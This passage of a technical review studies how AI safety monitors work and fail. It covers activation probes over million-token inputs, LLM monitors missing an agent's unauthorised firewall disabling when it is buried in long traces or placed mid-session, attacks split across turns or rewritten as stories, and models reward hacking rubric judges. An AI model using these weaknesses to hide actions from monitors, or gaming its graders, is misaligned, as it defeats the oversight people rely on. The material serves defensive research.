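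The information had mostly survived, since probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss. To see how this can happen, suppose fine-tuning rotates every activation vector from $x$ to $Rx$. A frozen probe with weights $w$ then computes $w^\top Rx$ instead of $w^\top x$. If the developer can estimate a matrix $A$ that undoes the rotation, the old probe works again:

$$w^\top A R x \approx w^\top x \quad \text{when } A \approx R^{-1}$$

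Duan estimated such a map by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models. The map repaired all 111 damaged probes in this part of the study. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original level. The developer needs no labels for this method but must have activations from the old model.

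Moving a probe to an entirely different model is harder, because the activation vectors may not even have the same length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a fixed list of reference texts, or anchors, $a_1, \ldots, a_k$:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos \frac{g(x)^\top g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}$$

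Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one long vector. Every model, whatever its size, then gives $k$ numbers per input. Rotating all the vectors leaves the angles between them unchanged, which may help explain why these probes also survived model updates better than ordinary ones. To use a probe on a new model, the developer only has to run the anchors through that model.

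The researchers treated each of six models in turn as the new one, and chose which probe to transfer by how well it worked on the others. Probes trained on the new model itself detected unsafe content with an AUROC of 0.949 on one dataset and 0.875 on another, while transferred probes scored 0.864 and 0.836. Transfer was less reliable on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where AUROC for identifying the correct answer fell from 0.891 to about 0.73. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model supplied all the labels for unsafe content, so the safety scores measure agreement with that model. A probe trained on those labels may miss unsafe content that the guard model's categories leave out.

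## Inputs longer than those seen in training

A monitor that catches a harmful request in a short prompt can miss the same request in a long one. Some language models accept inputs of about a million tokens, and coding agents often produce traces of more than 500,000, but benchmarks for agent monitors have rarely gone beyond 100,000. A probe scores every token and combines the scores into one verdict, and the rule for combining them largely determines how the probe's errors change with length.

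### Averages and maxima

Suppose a probe flags inputs whose average token score exceeds 0.5, and an input contains ten harmful tokens that score 10 each, while every other token scores 0. If the input is 100 tokens long, the average is 1 and the probe flags it. If the input is a million tokens long, the average is 0.0001 and the probe does not flag it.

Lowering the threshold for longer inputs helps only up to a point, because the scores of ordinary tokens also vary. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average over $n$ tokens has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The harmful tokens raise the average by $100/n$, which in standard deviations is

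$$\frac{100/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{n}}$$

That is 10 for 100 tokens, 3.2 for 1,000 and 0.1 for a million. At a million tokens, no threshold can separate the harmful input from chance variation.

A probe can instead average over short windows of text and keep only the highest result. A harmful passage then gets the same score however much text surrounds it, but every additional window is another chance of a false alarm. With $n$ independent windows that each have a false positive rate of $p$, the rate for the whole input is

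$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

If a probe wrongly flags one in a million harmless windows, and errors are independent across windows, it will flag 0.1% of harmless inputs that are 1,000 windows long and 63% of those that are a million windows long. Keeping the rate at 0.1% for a million windows requires a false-positive rate of one in a billion per window. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, raising the threshold from 4.75 to 6.0 standard deviations above the mean is enough. If their tail falls like $t^{-3}$, the threshold has to rise tenfold, and most of the harmful passages may then score below it.

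The same accumulation limits monitors that compare two runs of a request to detect a leak. Xu considered a response with $m$ parts, any of which is equally likely to carry the leak, where each part has a probability $q$ of differing harmlessly between runs. A monitor that compares $s$ parts and blocks the response if any of them differs has a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac12\Big[1 + \frac{s}{m}(1-q)^s\Big]$$

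With $q$ at 10%, the best choice of $s$ gives 67% for a response with ten parts and 52% for one with 100.

Averaging can weaken a signal even in short texts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines probes that subtract a language model's activations on two texts that differ only in the last token. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the two texts have identical activations before the last token. Averaging over $L$ tokens before subtracting therefore divides the last-token difference by $L$. The median $L$ was 17 to 20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in another, so the same difference would be about ten times weaker in the second. Using the last token instead of the average raised AUROC by 0.022 for one type of probe and left it unchanged for another.

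The choice between taking the maximum and averaging matters less if longer texts contain more evidence. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared hallucination detectors on answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. Taking the maximum clearly beat averaging on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but tied with it on answers from a 70-billion-parameter one. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least 10% of the entities checked lacked support, so longer answers needed more errors to qualify, and averaging diluted the evidence less.

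### Why softmax attention disperses

Attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens, is a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens themselves. An attention head, one of many such units in the model, gives each token $k$ a relevance score $z_k$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\theta}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{z_l/\theta}}$$

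The temperature $\theta$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on high-scoring tokens. In principle, a head can put nearly all its weight on the one token that matters, which would avoid the dilution of a plain average.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this can't last as inputs grow. Suppose every score lies within a fixed range of width $\delta$. The numerator is then at most $e^{\delta/\theta}$ times any term in the denominator, and at least $e^{-\delta/\theta}$ times any term. Since the denominator has $n$ terms,

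$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le \alpha_k \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Suppose the temperature is 1 and one token scores 10 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. That token gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 69% among 10,000, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep 96% among a million tokens, it would have to score about 16.9 higher than the others.

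The attention scores in a standard language model lie within a fixed range. The model's vocabulary is finite, its other layers are continuous functions, and attention outputs are averages, so no input, however long, can push the activations beyond certain bounds. Veličković and colleagues measured the range in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, and found that it averaged 5.69 across attention heads. A head with that range can give a single token at most 7% of its attention weight when there are 4,000 tokens, and at most 0.03% when there are a million.

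For the simplest architecture, with one attention head, Veličković and colleagues proved that errors must eventually occur as inputs get longer. If an input has one important item and $n-1$ copies of an unimportant one, then for large enough $n$ the weight on the important item is smaller than the computer's rounding error, and the network returns the same answer as if the item were absent. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model fails. One head in the larger Gemma 7B had attention scores with a range of 32.74, enough to focus on a single token at any practical length. A head may also spread its weight over many relevant tokens, which together keep a large share.

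They also trained a network with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 numbers and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 numbers, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384; guessing would give 10%. Some of this decline occurs because longer inputs require much finer distinctions. The numbers were random draws between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the two largest shrinks from about 0.06 with 16 numbers to 0.00006 with 16,384. Lowering the temperature when the attention weights were too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 numbers only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

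Other remedies make the weights depend on length or remove irrelevant tokens entirely. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which attributes retrieval failures at a million tokens to dispersion, studies a method that multiplies the scores by $s\ln n$, where $s$ is a tuned constant. At a temperature of 1, a token with a lead of $L$ over equal competitors then has a weight of

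$$\frac{n^{sL}}{n^{sL} + n - 1}$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows if $sL$ is greater than 1. The right multiplier depends on how many competitors score close to the top. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that this explains why earlier analyses recommended anything from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$. With too small a multiplier, the head can't separate the top competitors, and with too large a one its weight collapses onto very few tokens.

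Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In one version, the weight is $\max(z_k - \tau, 0)$, with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. A token that scores 10 higher than every other token gets all the weight, whether there are a thousand tokens or a million. A fixed rule can discard too much when many tokens matter, so they let each attention head learn how sharply to focus as length grows. Their model was trained on sequences of 64 tokens and was 95.3% accurate on a lookup task with sequences of 65,000 tokens. Remedies like these usually have to be part of the language model's training, so they are of little use to someone monitoring an existing model.

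### Probes for million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested how well different ways of combining scores work on long inputs. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

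For the long test prompts, the researchers surrounded short requests with related code from public repositories. The ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate short prompts. They used the same short prompts to set its threshold, minimising a weighted error. In that error, a false alarm counted ten times as much as a missed attack if it was on ordinary traffic, and 0.4 times as much if it was on a harmless question about security.

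The simplest design was the linear probe that averages over all tokens. The others mostly began by passing each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. An attention probe then combines the tokens with softmax weights, using several heads $h$ with learned vectors $q_h$ and $v_h$:

$$s_{\text{attention}} = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\; v_h^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}}$$

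A MultiMax probe keeps only the highest value for each head:

$$s_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_h \max_j\, v_h^\top y_j$$

The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, computes the attention average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. For a single head, that is

$$s_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\; v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

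They also tested an older design that runs a linear probe on each token, keeps a moving average in which each new score has a weight of one half, and takes the highest average. Finally, they tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The search arrived at a variant of MultiMax.

A probe can compute all these scores as the tokens arrive, using the same amount of memory however long the input is. An attention probe, for example, only needs to keep running totals of each numerator and denominator. Some exact monitors for formal rules can also process input as it arrives without needing more memory for longer inputs.

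The table gives the share of attacks each monitor missed and the share of ordinary prompts it flagged. The three Gemini models judged the text using written instructions.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
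| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
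| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The linear probe with averaging and the attention probe both did reasonably well on short attacks but missed most long ones, as expected from dilution and dispersion. Designs that take a maximum instead raised too many false alarms on long prompts. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. Averaging within windows before taking the maximum makes a single odd token less likely to trigger a false alarm, because several neighbouring tokens have to look harmful.

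The rolling-window probe's false positive rate rose much less than the formula for independent windows predicts. If its rate of 0.7% applied to prompts of 10,000 tokens, the formula would give a rate of 47% for prompts 90 times as long, but the measured rate was 1.23%. False alarms evidently depend more on what a prompt is about than on how many windows it contains. However, all the long prompts were mostly software code, and a million tokens of more varied text might cause more false alarms.

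Most of the miss rates on long attacks correspond to whole numbers out of 231, which suggests that there were 231 such attacks. If so, the rolling-window probe missed 7, AlphaEvolve's probe missed 11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14, and chance could explain these differences. The comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve's probe, because the search that produced it used some long prompts to choose which designs to keep, although none of the resulting probes were trained on those prompts.

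Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed its problem but took 22 times the computing resources. The activations for the long prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out during training. The rolling-window probe reached nearly the same weighted error after training only on short prompts. The rolling-window probe has no particular advantage when length does not change. On public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, its median AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.983 for the attention probe.

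### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, a language model judges only the inputs whose score from the rolling-window probe falls between two thresholds. To find the best thresholds, they sorted the inputs by probe score and started with a cascade that sent every input to the language model. They then calculated how the error would change if the probe took over the lowest-scoring inputs, the highest-scoring ones, or both. At each step, they made the change that added the least error per call saved. Some changes reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best cascade used the language model for less than 10% of inputs. The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weaker than the evidence that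 it is cheaper to run, because the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data.

The language model can't correct the probe's confident errors, because it never receives those inputs. If an averaging probe gives almost every long prompt a very low score, long attacks pass at the first stage. A developer therefore has to test the whole cascade on long inputs, even if the language model handles them well alone.

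Other changes in the input remained harder for the monitors than length. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% and 20.65% respectively. The linear probe with the moving average missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. No design was best on every test, and the new ways of combining scores did not substantially reduce the success of attacks adapted to the monitor.

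### Language models as monitors of long traces

A prompted monitor has no explicit rule for combining token scores, but it too can miss more as its input grows. This problem affects many tasks besides monitoring and is commonly called context rot. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) uses the term for the decline in a language model's abilities as its context gets longer.

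In 2026, researchers measured how input length affected three frontier models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took traces from MonitorBench in which an AI agent disables a firewall without permission, and added up to 800,000 tokens of harmless coding activity before the traces. The models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original traces. The models' instructions resembled those that Anthropic uses to review agent activity after the fact, and the researchers adjusted them for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless traces. They did not measure false positive rates exactly, so comparing one model at different lengths is more reliable than comparing different models.

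The position of the action also mattered. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the trace and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a monitor that answered without reasoning first. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also declined, but much less. A second test added an obviously malicious command to one step of a real coding session. All three models missed more of these commands in long sessions than in short ones, and detection was lowest when the command was in the middle.

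More reasoning usually improved recall, but Opus 4.6 did not use the larger reasoning allowance it was given, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from one when the harmless activity came before the MonitorBench trace. Reminders to look for malicious actions, placed after every tool call, helped with the obvious commands but not with the subtler MonitorBench actions when there were 300,000 harmless tokens on each side.

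Checking a session repeatedly as it grew improved detection, because each action was recent at one of the checks. More frequent checks helped more. They also take more computation: checking an 800,000-token session every 50,000 tokens means processing 6.8 million tokens over 16 checks, 8.5 times as many as one check at the end, unless the monitor can reuse earlier computation. False alarms can also accumulate, as they do when a probe takes the maximum over windows. If each check had an independent false positive rate of 2%, 16 checks would flag 28% of harmless sessions. Successive checks share most of their input, so the real figure would probably be lower.

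The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on contexts of 65,000 tokens. Training on real sessions with artificial one-line attacks greatly improved detection of similar commands but brought no statistically significant improvement on the padded MonitorBench traces. Training on made-up business records and a policy, such as a log of company spending and rules on who needs approval for what, helped slightly with the obvious commands but made the model worse on MonitorBench. More varied records did not solve the problem. The model had probably learned to spot commands that looked out of place more than to search long traces for harm.

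A monitor's training can carry over well to a new subject when length is not the main difficulty. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to recognise conversations in which a user seeks help with cyberattacks. When asked whether an agent had done anything dangerous, the models improved 75% as much as they did with training on agent traces. But on familiar material, they sometimes kept applying the old rule. For example, when asked whether the user was French, they still answered yes if the user was seeking help with cyberattacks. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this.

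Martin and Roger also found that such training made models less likely to leave a dangerous action out of a summary. This matters for monitoring systems that summarise a long session in pieces and then judge the summaries, because the final judge cannot detect an action that the summaries omit.

Extra text may affect a monitor without noticeably changing its average score. Irrelevant text before a question can change a language model's individual answers, some for the better and some for the worse, while leaving its overall accuracy almost the same. Running a monitor on the same traces with and without added activity shows which of its judgements change. The 2026 tests did this only for dangerous actions confined to a short part of a trace. They did not measure how well monitors detect harm spread over many steps, which would require connecting actions that each look acceptable.

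## Building a verdict from separate rules

A developer can't list every input an evaluator will meet, but can often list the standards a good response has to satisfy. A compositional specification consists of a finite set of criteria and a rule that combines the verdicts on them into one. Twenty yes-or-no criteria allow $2^{20}$ (about a million) patterns of answers, and the combining rule assigns a verdict to each. Every possible input produces one of these patterns, so the specification defines a verdict even on inputs nobody foresaw. Developers usually call the list of criteria a rubric when they use it to score responses, and a policy when a monitor enforces it.

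The verdict on a new input is correct if the evaluator judges that input correctly on each criterion, the criteria cover everything that matters, and the rule for combining these judgments is right.

### One reply, four combining rules

Suppose a parent writes that their eight-week-old baby has a fever and that a doctor examined the baby an hour ago. An assistant's reply meets three of four criteria.

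| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor examine the baby today | 3 | No |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | 3 | Yes |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 2 | Yes |
| Gives advice on feeding | 2 | Yes |

Whether the reply passes depends on how the developer combines these answers.

| Combining rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum: pass with at least 6 of the 10 points | Pass, with 7 points |
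| All must hold | Fail |
| Veto: fail any reply that does not send the parent to a doctor, pass the rest | Fail |
| Ordered exceptions: all must hold, but the first criterion does not apply if a doctor has already examined the baby | Pass |

If the reply had left out only the advice on feeding, it would pass under the weighted sum and the veto but fail under the other two rules. So no two of the four rules are equivalent, and judging the criteria more accurately does not help to choose between them. A weighted sum suits qualities that can make up for one another, such as a story's plot and style, but works poorly when one omission makes the rest of the answer useless.

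### How errors on the criteria add up

Let $E_i$ be the event that the evaluator misjudges criterion $i$. If the specification itself is right, the combined verdict can be wrong only if at least one of these events occurs. With $m$ criteria,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \Pr(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_m) \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Pr(E_i)$$

The second step, called the union bound, holds because the sum counts an input once for every criterion misjudged on it, while the union counts it only once. If each of twenty criteria has a 1% error rate, the verdict is therefore wrong on at most 20% of inputs. If the errors are independent, 18.2% of inputs have at least one error, and if the errors all fall on the same inputs, 1% do.

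When a response must meet every criterion to pass, an evaluator is more likely to fail a good response than to pass a bad one. With twenty criteria, a mistake on any of them is enough to fail a response that meets them all, while a response that violates one criterion can pass only if the evaluator misjudges that criterion. Long policies therefore tend to produce false alarms.

The error rates have to hold on deployment inputs. If they rise from 1% to 5% there, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. Some judges in current use already have error rates above 5%. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared language models' judgments on rubric criteria with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the majority on 7.9% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 17.1%. If errors were independent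 and occurred at the lower rate, 81% of responses judged on twenty criteria would have at least one criterion misjudged.

A weighted sum tolerates such errors better, because each one shifts the score only by that criterion's weight and random errors partly cancel. Suppose the error on each criterion's score has a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the errors on any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. The average of $m$ scores then has an error variance of

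$$\tau^2\left[\frac{1}{m} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)\rho\right]$$

With 20 criteria and uncorrelated errors, the standard deviation of the average error falls to $0.22\tau$. With a correlation of 0.5 it is $0.72\tau$, and adding more criteria cannot bring it below $0.71\tau$. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) derive the uncorrelated case in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* and warn that systematic or correlated errors do not average away. For example, a judge that mistakes a confident tone for accuracy is likely to score the same response too generously on many criteria.

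### Acceptable parts, unacceptable whole

Correct verdicts on the parts do not always determine the verdict on the whole. For example, if an agent may spend at most $200 in total, a monitor that checks each purchase separately against that limit can approve every purchase even when their sum exceeds it.

| First purchase | Second purchase | First acceptable alone? | Second acceptable alone? | Both together acceptable? |
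|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $120 | $120 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $250 | $20 | No | Yes | No |

The first two rows have the same verdicts on the parts but need different verdicts on the whole, so any rule that combines only the part verdicts gets one row wrong. The developer has to add a criterion about the total. Glukhov and colleagues describe the same problem with harmful instructions that a user collects in permissible pieces. Rules about order, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a file, also apply to the whole trace. Developers can state them exactly in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events.

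For open-ended responses, it is harder to predict which criterion is missing. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, note that separately scored criteria can miss how parts of a response interact. They therefore average a rubric score with an overall score for the whole response and, where the prompt sets exact limits such as a word count, the result of a small program that checks those limits. With this combination, Qwen3.5-35B's score on RewardBench 2 rose from 80.0 to 85.1, and the weaker Qwen3-30B's rose from 66.3 to 78.1. But because the scores are averaged, a response that satisfies the rubric and the program still gets at least two thirds of the reward under equal weights, however bad it is as a whole.

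### Rubrics as rewards

Bhattarai and colleagues used rubrics to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions about scientific and technical documents. A larger language model first wrote about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, from passages in the documents. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The Llama model writes 32 answers to a question without access to the passage.
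2. A judge, which is another language model, receives the passage, the rubric and one answer. It gives each criterion $j$ a score $s_j$ between 0 and the criterion's weight $w_j$.
3. The training program adds the scores and divides by the total weight, so the reward is $r = \sum_j s_j / \sum_j w_j$.
4. It subtracts the average reward of the other 31 answers, divides by the standard deviation of all 32 rewards, and uses the result for reinforcement learning.

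Training compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. Partial credit matters most early in training, when few answers meet every criterion but some are better than others. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out questions and improved on four outside reasoning benchmarks. The held-out result shows that the training carried over to new rubrics of the same kind, but not that those rubrics measure everything a reader would want.

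A language model can easily write a bad rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o picked the better of two responses in 55.6% of pairs on JudgeBench, a difficult test set. When it wrote a rubric from the prompt alone before judging, its accuracy fell to 42.9%.

Shen and colleagues propose recursive rubric decomposition. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then drafts criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most responses meet does little to distinguish between them. The procedure discards criteria that repeat others or that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, when the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to 20.

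The last step sets the weights. Under a weighted vote, the probability of preferring the wrong response is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

where $\mu$ lists how much better than chance each criterion is and $\Sigma$ describes how variable and correlated their errors are. Take 100 equally weighted criteria that each favour the better response 65% of the time, so that each $\mu_k$ is 0.3, and let each error have a variance of 1. The bound is 1.1% if the errors are independent and 86% if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Shen and colleagues estimate the correlations from unlabelled responses and reduce the weights of overlapping criteria. Two criteria that almost always agree get a weight of about 0.71 each, so together they count as 1.41 criteria instead of 2.

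The full method reached 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0% when all criteria had equal weight. Its accuracy depends heavily on good samples and fell to 60.3% when responses from a small Llama model replaced those from Gemini. The filter also relies on the strong model's responses being better, so it can discard a criterion that correctly identifies an exception.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a method from educational testing. It treats each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the question separates good responses from bad ones. The probability that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

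$$\Pr(\text{met} \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion. The reward is the most probable quality given the whole pattern of answers, starting from a normal distribution of quality. For example, take three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 1, and let quality have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that misses only the hardest criterion gets a reward of 0.34, and one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25. A sum with equal weights would score them the same.

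Averaged over four datasets, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with this reward than with a weighted sum. But each result comes from a single training run, and the differences for two other models were −0.2 and 0.1 points. The evidence that this reward can reduce judging is clearer. Yazdani and colleagues judged only the most informative half of the criteria and came within 0.1 points of the result from a weighted sum of all of them.

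The model assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality and are otherwise independent. That was roughly true, but criteria with similar wording remained correlated after the model accounted for quality. A missed emergency referral lowers the estimate of quality but doesn't decide the verdict on its own.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Optimisation can exploit both the judge's errors and the gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the first effect by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had just started to credit and measured the share of these credits that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with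 no upward trend.

In a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these wrongful awards as GPT-OSS-120B overall, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions, so the two judges may share weaknesses that a vote between them would not remove. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, also finds that judges err mostly by accepting responses they should reject. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%.

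The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that reward answers for including content but do not cover important failings.

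*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. It reports on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics and scored on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on a medical benchmark's detailed criteria, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

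| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure clause | 36.8 | 35.0 |
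| As above, but with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

After training with the weighted sum, the model's answers were four times as long as before. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. An experiment on the original model's answers shows why the reward encouraged this. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

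The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns credit only if all its criteria are met and its failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", does not apply. Suppose a group has three independent criteria that the model meets 90%, 90% and 10% of the time. Meeting one of the easy criteria one percentage point more often raises the group's chance of credit by 0.09 percentage points, while the same improvement on the hard criterion raises it by 0.81. If the criteria were simply added with equal weights, both improvements would raise the score by the same amount.

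Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training, so the combining rule matters. But it does not seem to be the main cause, because appropriateness was still 17 points below the original model's with a single group, where no criterion can compensate for another. No rubric criterion penalised burying the key advice under correct but unrequested material, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Strictness isn't essential, since groups that gave partial credit did about as well (36.3).

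The damage also depends on the task. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised it by 16 points in writing. A language model applied the physicians' criteria throughout. Two judges without a rubric disagreed on whether the repaired model was better than the original.

Other repairs change how much credit each criterion contributes. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) reduces a criterion's credit when the response has failed another criterion that it depends on. For example, a correct dose receives little credit if the diagnosis was wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) picks a new random subset of the criteria at each training step and scores all answers to a prompt on that subset, to reduce the reward for using fixed templates. Neither method adds missing criteria to the rubric.

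### Monitors that read a written policy

Guard models with fixed categories generalise unevenly to new areas. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such models and found that Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on cases derived from the EU's AI Act. Supplying a written policy with each conversation is meant to avoid this problem.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such policies. It paired 1,000 conversations with three kinds of policy. In the simplest kind, each rule applies independently. The second adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make one stricter. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms that the policy defines. The table gives the share of cases in which a model identified exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

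| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented vocabulary | 33.0 | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Part of the decline comes from the larger number of rules. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's results on whole policies would correspond to an accuracy per rule of about 96% for both of the first two kinds of policy and 94% for the kind with invented vocabulary. The larger number of rules could therefore explain the whole fall from 54.0% to 35.3%. However, the types of error also changed. With independent rules, models often reacted to a keyword and missed that the chatbot had rejected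 the idea or was quoting someone. When rules had exceptions, most models' errors came mainly from the exceptions, often because a phrase resembled the exception's condition although the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply.

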